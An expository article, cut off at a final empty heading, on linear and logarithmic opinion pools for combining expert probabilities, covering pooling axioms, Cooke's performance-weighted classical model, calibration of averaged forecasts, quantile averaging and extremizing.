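# Linear and logarithmic opinion pools: combining expert probabilities

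## 1961 to 1987: the two pools and the axioms that separate them

An opinion pool is a formula that combines several people's probabilities for the same question into one. A panel of climate scientists may need one to give a government a single figure, and a statistician may need one to merge estimates from several studies. The two formulas that dominate the literature are the linear pool, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, or log pool, which takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales the results to sum to 1. Both are easy to compute, but no formula has every attractive property, so the long argument over them is about which properties a pooled probability should have. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the first quarter-century of that argument in *Combining Probability Distributions* and added an annotated bibliography. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025),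 in *Opinion Pooling*, still found no strategy that works for every occasion.

A probability distribution assigns probabilities that sum to 1 to a set of mutually exclusive outcomes. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. A pool can be miscalibrated even when every expert is calibrated, and the linear pool tends to be underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both scores.

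### The two formulas

Take n experts with weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative, which sum to 1. For any event A, the linear pool is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

The log pool starts from single outcomes. For each outcome x,

P(x) = c · P₁(x)^w₁ · P₂(x)^w₂ · … · Pₙ(x)^wₙ

where c is whatever constant makes the total 1. The probability of a compound event, such as "x or y", then comes from adding up its outcomes.

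Suppose two equally weighted experts put an event at 1% and 10%. The linear pool is their average, 5.5%. For the log pool, the geometric mean of 1% and 10% is 3.16%, and that of the complements, 99% and 90%, is 94.39%. These add to 97.55%, and rescaling them to add to 100% gives the event 3.2%. Averaging the experts' log odds gives the same answer, because on a yes-or-no question the odds from an equal-weight log pool are the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The log pool reacts much more strongly to extreme opinions. If the first expert moves from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool falls from 5.5% to 5.0%, while the log pool falls from 3.2% to 0.3%.

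At the limit, this sensitivity becomes a veto, because if one expert gives an outcome zero probability, so does the log pool, however likely everyone else thinks it is. If every outcome gets a zero from at least one expert, all the products are zero and the pool is undefined. For that reason, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the log pool only for experts who give every outcome a positive probability.

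The linear pool got its name from a decision problem that the statistician Mervyn Stone considered in 1961. A group must act together, and its members share a utility function, meaning that they value the possible results alike, but they disagree about the probabilities. L. J. Savage had proposed a group minimax rule for this problem. Each member estimates how much expected utility the group would lose by taking a given act instead of that member's favourite, and the group chooses the act whose largest estimated loss is smallest. As Savage remarked, the rule is undemocratic. Only the range of opinions matters, so ninety-nine people who share one view have no more influence than a single dissenter.

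Stone's alternative, the "opinion pool", was to average the distributions and choose the act with the highest expected utility under the average. Equal weights make the procedure democratic. Stone looked for a modest guarantee that the group's choice would do at least as well, under the true probabilities, as the worst of the choices its members would have made alone. Even this guarantee needed special conditions, either on the opinions of a group of two or on the acts and utilities.

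In *Group decisions in the face of differences of opinion*, Bacharach (1975) derived the linear pool from each of two sets of axioms about how a group should rank acts. A third set, which also seems reasonable, rules out any method that combines probabilities separately from utilities.

### Pooling event by event

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, gave a stronger argument for the linear pool. They proved that with three or more outcomes, only linear pools meet two conditions. First, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Second, the pool satisfies unanimity, meaning that if all experts hold the same distribution, the pool returns it.

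To see why, let f be the function that pools the experts' probabilities for A, g the one for B, and h the one for "A or B", where A and B are mutually exclusive. Write x for the list of the experts' probabilities for A and y for the list for B. Probabilities of exclusive events add, so h(x + y) = f(x) + g(y). The two conditions together ensure that if every expert gives an event probability zero, so does the group. Setting y to zero therefore gives h = f, and setting x to zero gives h = g, so all events share one additive function. An additive function whose values stay between 0 and 1 must be a weighted sum, and unanimity makes the weights sum to 1. The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, because the only constraint is then that the pooled probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 1, which many formulas satisfy.

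Dietrich and List point out a drawback of applying the same function to every event. Each expert then has the same weight on every event, so a panel can't give its hail specialist extra weight on hail alone without risking probabilities that don't sum to 1.

McConway also proved that event-by-event pooling is equivalent to marginalization, the property that the pooled probability of an event does not depend on which other events the group pools. If the pooled probability of A depends only on the experts' probabilities for A, removing other events cannot change it. Conversely, suppose marginalization holds and the question is reduced to "A or not A". The pooled probability of A stays the same, and it can depend only on the experts' probabilities for A because they supply nothing else.

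The log pool lacks this property. Take three equally weighted experts and three outcomes:

| | A | B | C | Not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Log pool over A, B, C | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Log pool over A, not A | 32.5% | – | – | 67.5% |

The linear pool gives A 33.3% either way. The gap here is less than a point, but it can be much larger. Suppose two experts both give A 50%, but one gives B 49% and C 1%, and the other gives B 1% and C 49%. If the question is only whether A happens, the logarithmic pool gives A 50%. Over all three outcomes, the geometric means are 50%, 7% and 7%, and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises A to 78.1%. A rises because the experts' disagreement about B and C lowers the geometric means of both.

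The log pool can give an event a different probability from the one all the experts agree on. Elkin and Pettigrew distinguish agreement on a single event from agreement on a whole distribution, which the log pool does preserve. Whoever writes the questionnaire can also raise or lower the pooled probability of A by dividing the alternatives to A into more or fewer outcomes.

Dietrich and List doubt that pooling event by event is a sound general requirement. They see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on the experts' probabilities for "snow or wind", and not on what each expert thinks about snow and wind separately. They defend the log pool for the way it handles evidence.

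### Updating before or after pooling

Madansky's *Externally Bayesian Groups* (1964), a RAND Corporation memorandum, introduced an axiom of group rationality, which requires the group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule. The memorandum gave its name to a property of pools called external Bayesianity. A pool has this property if, when all the experts share the same evidence and interpret it alike, updating their individual probabilities and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.

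Suppose two equally weighted experts assign an event probabilities of 10% and 50%. They then see evidence that is four times as probable if the event is true as if it is false, which multiplies each expert's odds by 4.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Log pool | 25.0%, then 57.1% | 30.8% and 80.0%, then 57.1% |
| Linear pool | 30.0%, then 63.2% | 30.8% and 80.0%, then 55.4% |

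The log pool gives the same result whether we update before or after pooling, for any probabilities and any weights that sum to 1. Let L(x) be the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if outcome x is true. Updating multiplies each Pᵢ(x) by L(x), apart from rescaling. Pooling the updated opinions then gives a product of terms (Pᵢ(x)L(x))^wᵢ, in which L(x) has the exponent w₁ + … + wₙ. Since the weights sum to 1, this is the old pool times L(x), which is also the result of pooling first. If two experts each had a weight of 1, the exponent would be 2, and evidence of 4 to 1 would count as 16 to 1. That is double counting when the experts share one piece of evidence, but there is a case for multiplying odds when each holds independent evidence.

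With the linear pool, updating the average gives a different result from averaging the updated probabilities, because updating the average also shifts weight towards the experts who found the evidence less surprising. In the example, suppose the evidence has probability 80% if the event is true and 20% if it is false. The first expert expected the evidence with probability 26% and the second with 50%. Applying Bayes' rule to the average changes the equal weights to 34% and 66%. With these weights, the experts' updated probabilities of 30.8% and 80.0% average to 63.2%. Updating each expert individually and then averaging keeps the weights equal. Someone who thinks that one of the experts is right, without knowing which, has good reason to want the shift in weight.

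A group that returns to its old weights after each new piece of evidence can lose money for certain. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) imagine a company board split into two equal blocs. One bloc gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses the figures. Both blocs consider the factories independent, so both give a 5/9 chance that exactly one succeeds. The board therefore pays $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if exactly one succeeds. Then the anvil factory fails. The board's average probability that the balloon factory will succeed is still 1/2, so it pays another $18,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded instead, a matching bet on the balloon factory's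 success would have led to the same loss.

The board's first average implied a probability of 5/9 for balloons once anvils failed. When the board averaged its members' updated probabilities, it went back to 1/2. It could have avoided this inconsistency by pooling once and then updating the pooled distribution, but the group's probability would no longer be the average of its members' current probabilities.

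Russell and colleagues prove that a linear pool gives the same result whether updating comes before or after pooling only if one expert has all the weight. The same is true of any rule that pools event by event. Suppose such a rule gives the same result in both orders. If every expert gives A probability zero, learning that A is false changes no expert's probabilities, so it can't change the group's either, and the group must already have given A probability zero. But a rule that pools event by event and preserves unanimous zeros is a linear pool, so it must give one expert all the weight. Any other pool must therefore give up either marginalization or external Bayesianity.

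Two plain conditions single out the linear pool, but external Bayesianity and unanimity together don't single out the log pool. They also allow versions whose weights vary with the experts' opinions, as long as the weights are the same for any two sets of opinions that shared evidence could turn into each other. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved the log pool unique under certain regularity conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the externally Bayesian formulas and gave conditions under which they reduce to the geometric average. Dietrich and List call the extra axioms technical and "arguably not independently compelling", which seems fair. The case for external Bayesianity itself is stronger, because without it someone who controls when a fact comes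 out can steer the group's probability.

### Impossibility results and replies

Some theorists concluded that no pool is acceptable. Norman Dalkey, who studied group estimates at the RAND Corporation, published an impossibility theorem in 1972. It concerns a single function that pools the experts' probabilities for every event, including conditional probabilities. Such a function must be additive, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, which makes it a weighted average. It must also be multiplicative, because the probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

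A weighted average of the experts' probabilities for "A and B" usually differs from the product of their averages for A and for B given A. Suppose an expert with weight w gives 100% to A and to B given A, while everyone else gives 50% to each. The experts' probabilities for "A and B" are then 100% and 25%, which average to w + (1 − w)/4. Averaging A and B given A separately and multiplying gives (w + (1 − w)/2)². The two results are equal only if w² = w, so w must be 0 or 1. The same holds for every expert's weight, and the weights sum to 1, so the two methods always agree only if one expert has all the weight.

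Bordley and Wolff (1981), in *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*, rejected the premise, which they called the context-free assumption. They questioned why the group's probability should depend only on the experts' numbers and never on the event itself. Several known methods do not make this assumption. Bordley and Wolff also answered Dalkey's second argument, that a Bayesian treatment works only if all experts but one know nothing about the event. Dalkey had assumed that the experts' estimates are statistically independent both overall and once the truth is known. These two assumptions conflict when two experts are informed, because a high estimate from one raises the probability of the event, and therefore of a high estimate from the other. Dalkey himself had advised people to keep using group probabilities but avoid the manipulations that expose the inconsistency.

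In 1977 Robert Laddaga objected that averaging can make events dependent even when every expert considers them independent. In the company board example, both blocs consider the factories independent, but the averaged distribution gives a probability of 2/9 that both succeed, where independence would require 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, replied by proving that, with three or more outcomes, any rule that pools event by event, gives zero probability to any event that every expert does, and always preserves independence must copy a single expert.

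Giving up event-by-event pooling does little to preserve independence. In 1987 Christian Genest and Carl Wagner extended the result to a large class of pools over five or more outcomes. The log pool would have kept the board's two factories independent, since there are only four combined outcomes, but it can fail with the six outcomes of a die. Suppose one expert thinks the die is fair, and another thinks 2 has a probability of 30%, 4 has 3.3%, and each other face has one sixth. On both views, "even" is independent of "multiple of three". The equal-weight log pool gives "even" a probability of 48.2% overall and 50% among the multiples of three, so the two events are no longer independent.

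Losing independence seems harmless when the independence is accidental. If a loaded die happens to make two events independent, nobody learns anything from that about how dice work. Lehrer and Wagner made the same point with racehorses. Someone who gives horses a, b and c chances of 1/9, 2/9 and 4/9 has made "a or b wins" independent of "b or c wins", probably without noticing, and would not care if a pool undid it. Dietrich and List distinguish this from independence that reflects causal structure, which they think is more worth preserving. The independence of the two factories may well be of the causal kind, which would count against the linear pool. Lehrer and Wagner conceded that in some cases, such as repeated trials, independence matters and averaging can produce anomalies.

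Averaging avoids an inconsistency that can arise in majority voting. Suppose one judge accepts p, q and "p and q", a second accepts only p, and a third only q. Majorities accept p and accept q but reject "p and q". If the verdicts are treated as probabilities of 1 and 0, the averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent. Conditions that lead to the linear pool for probabilities allow only dictatorship for true-or-false verdicts. But this advantage does not extend to strategic reporting, as Dietrich and List (2023) proved in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*. Except when there is only a single yes-or-no question, every rule that respects consensus and has no dictator lets some expert gain by misreporting. Under the linear pool, an expert who believes 70% and expects the group to end at 50% can raise the group's probability by reporting 100%.

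Most of these theorems assume that the group pools every logical combination of its events. A panel asked about a blizzard and an interest-rate rise must also pool probabilities for "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise", even though that combination may interest nobody. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, required only that the group pool each event's negation as well. What event-by-event pooling implies then depends on how the events are logically connected. If they all concern whether one quantity lies below successive thresholds, formulas other than averages become possible. For example, the group could square the average probability of each "below" event and give the remainder to "above".

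For a list of logically unrelated yes-or-no questions, whether the pool must be linear depends on how much consensus the group must preserve. If it need only preserve unanimous certainties, non-linear pools remain available. For example, when A, B and C are pooled as separate yes-or-no questions, the log pool gives each 32.5%, a total of 97.4%. That total is incoherent for three outcomes of which one must happen, but coherent for three unrelated events. Dietrich and List derive the linear pool for three or more such questions only from a stronger condition. If every expert's probabilities are compatible with certainty about some combination of the events, the group's probabilities must be too. The log pool fails this condition in the example, because each expert's probabilities sum to 100%, which is compatible with certainty that at least one of the three events will happen, while the group's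 total of 97.4% is not.

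## 1991 to 2014: testing pooled distributions against outcomes

The axioms show which properties each pool has, but not which pool forecasts better. Testing that requires questions with checkable answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built a pooling method around such questions and described it in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts have since used this method, called the "classical model", in studies of nuclear safety, volcanoes, foodborne disease and ice sheets. The experts in these studies estimate quantities, so each gives a distribution, usually as three quantiles. An expert's 5% quantile is the value they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below.

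### How the classical model sets the weights

Each expert first gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for seed questions from the same field as the questions of interest. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst does or soon will. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes how the responses are then scored.

The three quantiles divide the number line into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the bins should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run. Let pₖ be these expected shares, sₖ the shares observed over N seed questions, and

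T = 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

For a calibrated expert and independent questions, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds T, which is the p-value of a test of the expert's accuracy. With ten seed questions, an expert whose intervals contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. A badly overconfident expert, with three answers below the 5% quantile, three above the 95% quantile and two in each middle bin, scores 0.0018.

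The information score is higher for narrower distributions. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution with respect to a uniform distribution over that range, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), where rₖ is the share of the range that bin k occupies. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, while quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

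An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pool itself the highest product of scores on the seed questions. The result is a linear pool with what are called performance weights. Calibration affects these weights much more than information does, because the calibration scores in the example differ by a factor of 300 and the information scores by a factor of 5, so experts gain little by giving narrow intervals that miss the answers.

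### Performance weights against equal weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two kinds of weights in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. On the seed questions that set the weights, performance weighting had the higher product of scores in all but one study, typically by a factor of 3.4. In 12 studies, a version that also adjusts the weights for each question gave all the weight to the panel's best expert.

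*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes two objections to comparisons of this kind. They judge the pools by the same product of scores that determines the weights, which may favour Cooke's method, and they test the pools on the same questions used to set the weights. The choice of cut-off makes the second problem worse, because it maximizes the score used to compare the pools.

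In 2008, Robert Clemen criticized the practice of scoring a pool on the same seed questions used to set its weights. He left out one question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and scored the pool on the omitted question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, a result that chance could easily produce. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the test to more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but none when they later examined 40.

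Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts give heads an 80% and a 20% chance, and ten tosses yield five heads and five tails. Weights proportional to the likelihood of the data are equal, and the pool gives heads 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert's weight rises to 4/5, and the pool gives heads 68% and the missing tail 32%. Removing a head shifts the weights toward the second expert by the same amount. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood falls to about 1% of what equal weights achieve. Removing an answer always tilts the weights against it, so the bias is real. On ten fresh tosses that also split evenly, weights of 4/5 and 1/5 would lower the likelihood by only about half.

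Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, averaging over every possible split. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42.

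The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower distributions, not from better calibration. In the 49 studies, the mean calibration score on the test questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Whether the narrower distributions are worth the lower calibration score depends on how the two are weighed, and multiplying the information and calibration scores is only one way to do it. The individual tests are also weak. A study with ten seed questions leaves two for testing, and a pool still gets a calibration score of about 0.19 when one of the two answers falls outside its 90% interval.

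In 2014, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues ran a test that partly avoids the objection about the yardstick. They used every possible split of 62 studies, and the performance-weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight pool's in 74% of 75 million predictions.

Equal weights would make sense if the differences between experts were only noise. To test this, Cooke and colleagues created artificial experts by randomly shuffling the answers within each panel, a thousand times per study. If skill did not persist from question to question, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Their conclusion that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights goes too far, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to measure it well. In an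 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of them received no weight in some splits and all of it in others.

Calleo points out that the calibration score uses a chi-square test that assumes independent questions, but seed questions often share a cause, such as one economic shock that affects several countries. A single surprise can then push many answers into the same bins and make a calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. In simulations with strongly dependent questions, the test rejected 14% of calibrated experts at the nominal 5% level when there were 10 questions, and 68% when there were 100. In three real studies from the social sciences, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

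The simplest correction is to compute the score as if there were fewer questions. Cooke's software already had a setting for this, but no statistical rule for choosing its value. Calleo reduced the effective number of questions by factors of 1.25 to 2 in 45 published studies, and more than 5% of the weight moved in 29% to 44% of the studies. Estimating the right factor is harder, because all experts are scored against the same answers, so a surprise that nobody could have foreseen looks much like a shared bias.

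### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

A linear pool can be uncalibrated even when every expert is perfectly calibrated, and better weights can't fix this. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that averaging two different calibrated distributions gives an uncalibrated one. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved the same for probabilities of events, with any number of forecasts and any positive weights.

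The proof for two forecasts is short. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let p and q be calibrated forecasts, and let m = wp + (1 − w)q be their linear pool. When the first forecaster says p, the event happens with frequency p, so the average of Y·p equals the average of p². It follows that Cov(Y, p) = Var(p), and likewise for q. Therefore

Cov(Y, m) = w Var(p) + (1 − w) Var(q)

Var(m) = w² Var(p) + (1 − w)² Var(q) + 2w(1 − w) Cov(p, q)

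Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Cov(Y, m) − Var(m) = w(1 − w) · E[(p − q)²]

The last step holds because both forecasts average to the overall rate of the event. If the pool were calibrated, the difference would be zero, but it is positive whenever both experts have some weight and sometimes disagree. The best straight line for predicting the outcome from the pool then has a slope, Cov(Y, m)/Var(m), above 1. On average, the true frequency is further from the overall rate than the pool's forecast is, so the pool is underconfident.

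Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two experts each receive a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signals are independent given the outcome. Each expert reports 80% or 20% and is calibrated. If both report 80%, each signal multiplies the odds by 4, so the true odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 94.1%. The linear pool gives 80%, as do the log pool and any other pool that preserves unanimity. If the experts disagree, the equal-weight linear and log pools both correctly give 50%. The slope in this example is 1.47, because 94.1% is 1.47 times as far from 50% as 80% is.

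If the two experts had seen the same signal, 80% would be right. The experts report the same numbers in both cases, so no formula based only on those numbers can determine whether 80% or 94.1% is right. That depends on how much evidence the experts share. The best solution would be to pool the evidence itself, but Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) note in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that this is often impossible because forecasters reveal their distributions without the information behind them.

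Past forecasts can substitute for that knowledge. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed the beta-transformed linear pool, which averages the probabilities and then applies the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution to the result. Its parameters are the experts' weights and two positive numbers, α and β, that set the shape of the curve. When α = β = 1, the curve is a straight line and the linear pool is unchanged. Equal values above 1 push probabilities away from 50%, and unequal values can also correct a tendency to forecast too high or too low. In the two-signal example, α = β = 3 turns 80% into 94.2%, turns 20% into 5.8% and leaves 50% unchanged, which is almost exactly right.

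Ranjan and Gneiting used a simulation and rain forecasts to show how this recalibration can improve on the linear pool. The rain forecasts came from statistical models and the US National Weather Service. Estimating α and β requires earlier outcomes, so the method suits daily rain forecasts better than a one-off panel. Extremizing, which usually multiplies the log odds by a factor above 1, makes a similar correction.

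### When extra spread helps

Averaging distributions for a quantity has a similar effect. The variance of an equal-weight linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between the means always widens the pool. If the experts are calibrated, this makes the pool too wide. If their distributions are too narrow, the added width counteracts the narrowness, and Gneiting and Ranjan attribute much of the linear pool's success to this.

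Experts' distributions are usually too narrow. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) found that only 140 of the 530 experts in the 49 studies passed the calibration test at the 5% level, while equal-weight pools of the same experts passed in 47 studies. The extra width that Hora, and later Ranjan and Gneiting, identified as a defect of linear pools therefore helps most real panels. This is luck, since nothing ensures that experts disagree by the amount needed to offset their overconfidence.

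### Averaging quantiles instead of probabilities

An analyst with three quantiles from each expert can also average the 5% quantiles, the medians and the 95% quantiles separately. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the resulting distribution has the same mean as the equal-weight linear pool but a lower variance. The table compares the methods for two equally weighted experts whose distributions are normal with means 0 and 4.

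| | Both variances 1 | Variances 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | mean 2, variance 5 | mean 2, variance 9 |
| Quantile average | mean 2, variance 1 | mean 2, variance 4 |
| Log pool | mean 2, variance 1 | mean 0.4, variance 1.8 |

When the experts' variances are equal, the quantile average and the log pool are the same distribution. Its 90% interval here runs from 0.4 to 3.6 and excludes both experts' medians, while the linear pool's runs from −1.3 to 5.3. Its variance would still be 1 if the second expert's mean were 40 instead of 4. When the variances are unequal, the two methods give different results, because the log pool moves towards the more confident expert and the quantile average does not.

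Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler tested the linear pool and the quantile average on forecasts of growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from many research groups, adopted quantile averaging.

Cooke and colleagues call it "a very common and rather severe mistake". If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke's 2022 paper tested the method on the 49 studies, using the same seed questions for weighting and testing:

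| | Failed at the 5% level | Failed at the 0.1% level | Mean information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 28 studies | 15 studies | 1.03 |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 2 studies | 1 study | 0.49 |
| Performance-weighted linear pool | 3 studies | 1 study | 1.01 |

The quantile average is about as informative as the performance-weighted pool but much less reliable. Its point forecasts were also worse. Cooke and colleagues asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both linear pools were close to 200, because a few very high guesses raise an average of medians much more than they raise the median of a pool. Across 570 predictions, errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times as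 large as those of the performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions, and a smaller part came from the weights.

These results need not contradict the success with economic forecasts. Professional forecasters of growth and inflation see much the same data, so their distributions probably overlap, and averaging quantiles then loses little information. Technical panels often produce intervals that don't overlap at all. Such disagreement is evidence of how uncertain the answer is, and averaging quantiles discards it.

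Cooke accepts quantile averaging for interpolation. Suppose experts have given distributions for how widely a pollutant plume spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres from its source, and an analyst needs one for 15 kilometres. A linear pool of the two may be wider than the distribution at 20 kilometres, which makes no sense when uncertainty grows with distance. The two distributions describe different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't reflect disagreement among the experts.

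### Trimming and intermediate averages

Trimmed pools, which Victor Richmond Jose and colleagues proposed in 2014, adjust the spread by leaving out some forecasts. Removing the outermost forecasts narrows a linear pool, which helps if the pool is underconfident, while removing the innermost ones widens it, which helps if it is overconfident. For example, if five experts give normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0, 3, 4, 5 and 8, their equal-weight pool has variance 7.8. Removing the experts at 0 and 8 lowers the variance to 1.7, and removing only the one at 4 raises it to 9.5. As with the beta transformation, the analyst needs past outcomes to know whether to trim the outermost or innermost forecasts, and how many.

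Newer methods combine the two kinds of averaging. On a graph of cumulative distributions, the linear pool averages vertically, taking the mean of the probabilities at each value, and the quantile average works horizontally. In 2025, James Taylor and Xiaochun Meng proposed averaging along a slanted line. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng let the slope change across the distribution, after finding in forecasts of Covid deaths that one method can be better in the tails and the other in the centre. With suitable settings, the combined distribution can be narrower than the quantile average or wider than the linear pool.

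Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, studied a family of pools that includes both the linear and the log pool. Each pool raises the experts' probabilities to a power r, averages them, takes the r-th root and rescales the results to sum to 1. The linear pool has r = 1, and the log pool is the limit as r approaches 0. For every r from 0 to 1, the pool's log score is at least as good as the average of the experts' log scores, whichever outcome occurs. This is because the pool's values before rescaling are never below the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, whose logarithm is the average of their log probabilities. These values sum to at most 1 across all outcomes, so rescaling never lowers them. Outside this range of r, they found cases where the pool scores worse than the experts' average.

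The guarantee covers both classic pools and does not favour either. For the two experts who gave an event 1% and 10%, the scores are:

| Log score (lower is better) | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two experts | 3.45 | 0.058 |
| Log pool | 3.43 | 0.033 |
| Linear pool | 2.90 | 0.057 |

The linear pool loses much less if the unlikely event happens, and the log pool scores slightly better if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is above about 4%, the linear pool has the better expected score.

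## 2014 to 2026: pooling yes-or-no forecasts, from geopolitics to AI

On a yes-or-no question, both classic pools give a probability between the lowest and the highest that the experts report. When the experts hold separate evidence, the right answer can lie outside that range, as in the two-signal example, where reports of 80% and 80% should yield 94.1%. Extremizing is the usual remedy. The analyst averages the forecasters' log odds and multiplies the result by a factor d, normally above 1:

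pooled log odds = d × average of the forecasters' log odds

With d = 1, this is the geometric mean of odds. A factor of 1.5 raises a pooled forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to 84% (odds of 5.2 to 1). It lowers 25% to 16% and leaves 50% unchanged.

### Why averages are too cautious

Jonathan Baron and colleagues explained the need for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One reason is that random errors pull an average of probabilities towards 50%, because a forecaster who should say 95% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. Suppose three forecasters see evidence that warrants 95%. One gets it right, and the other two misjudge the odds by a factor of 5 in opposite directions, so they report 79.2% and 99.0%. The average of the three is 91.0%, while the median and the geometric mean of odds both give 95%.

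The other reason applies to the median and the geometric mean of odds as well. Forecasters who know they lack some of the relevant information stay closer to 50% than someone with all of it would, and averaging doesn't undo that caution. Because random error doesn't shift the median, Baron and colleagues suggest using it to separate the two effects.

The right factor d therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains extremizing with a model in which forecasters differ because they have or use different information. If everyone has the same evidence and reads it correctly, d should be 1. If n forecasters start from a prior of 50% and hold independent evidence, the pooled log odds should be the sum of theirs, so d should be n. Most real groups fall between these two cases. Even people who read the same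 articles about an election may use different parts of them.

The prior matters too. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that, strictly, extremizing should push the average away from the prior and not just towards the nearer of 0 and 1. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 10%, and two experts with independent evidence each raise it to 25%. Each has evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, so the two together turn prior odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, or 50%. The usual formula would push 25% down. To avoid this, the analyst can multiply only the distance from the prior:

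pooled log odds = prior log odds + d × (average log odds − prior log odds)

With d = 2, this gives the correct 50%.

### The Good Judgment data

The best-known test of extremizing used data from the Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011 and recruited thousands of people to forecast political events for a US intelligence research agency. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, pooled the forecasts of over 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Extremized log odds had a better Brier score than every other rule they tested, including the average probability, the median, the geometric mean of odds and the beta-transformed linear pool. The geometric mean of odds without extremizing beat the average and the median but lost to some of the more complex rules.

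The best factor lay somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921, a range that would turn a pooled 70% into anything from 73% to 97%. Critics also objected that anyone who picks the factor after seeing the outcomes can make extremizing look good. Besides extremizing, the project's own algorithm gave extra weight to people with good track records who updated often, and it set the amount of extremizing by how diverse and sophisticated the group was.

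### A factor for the worst case

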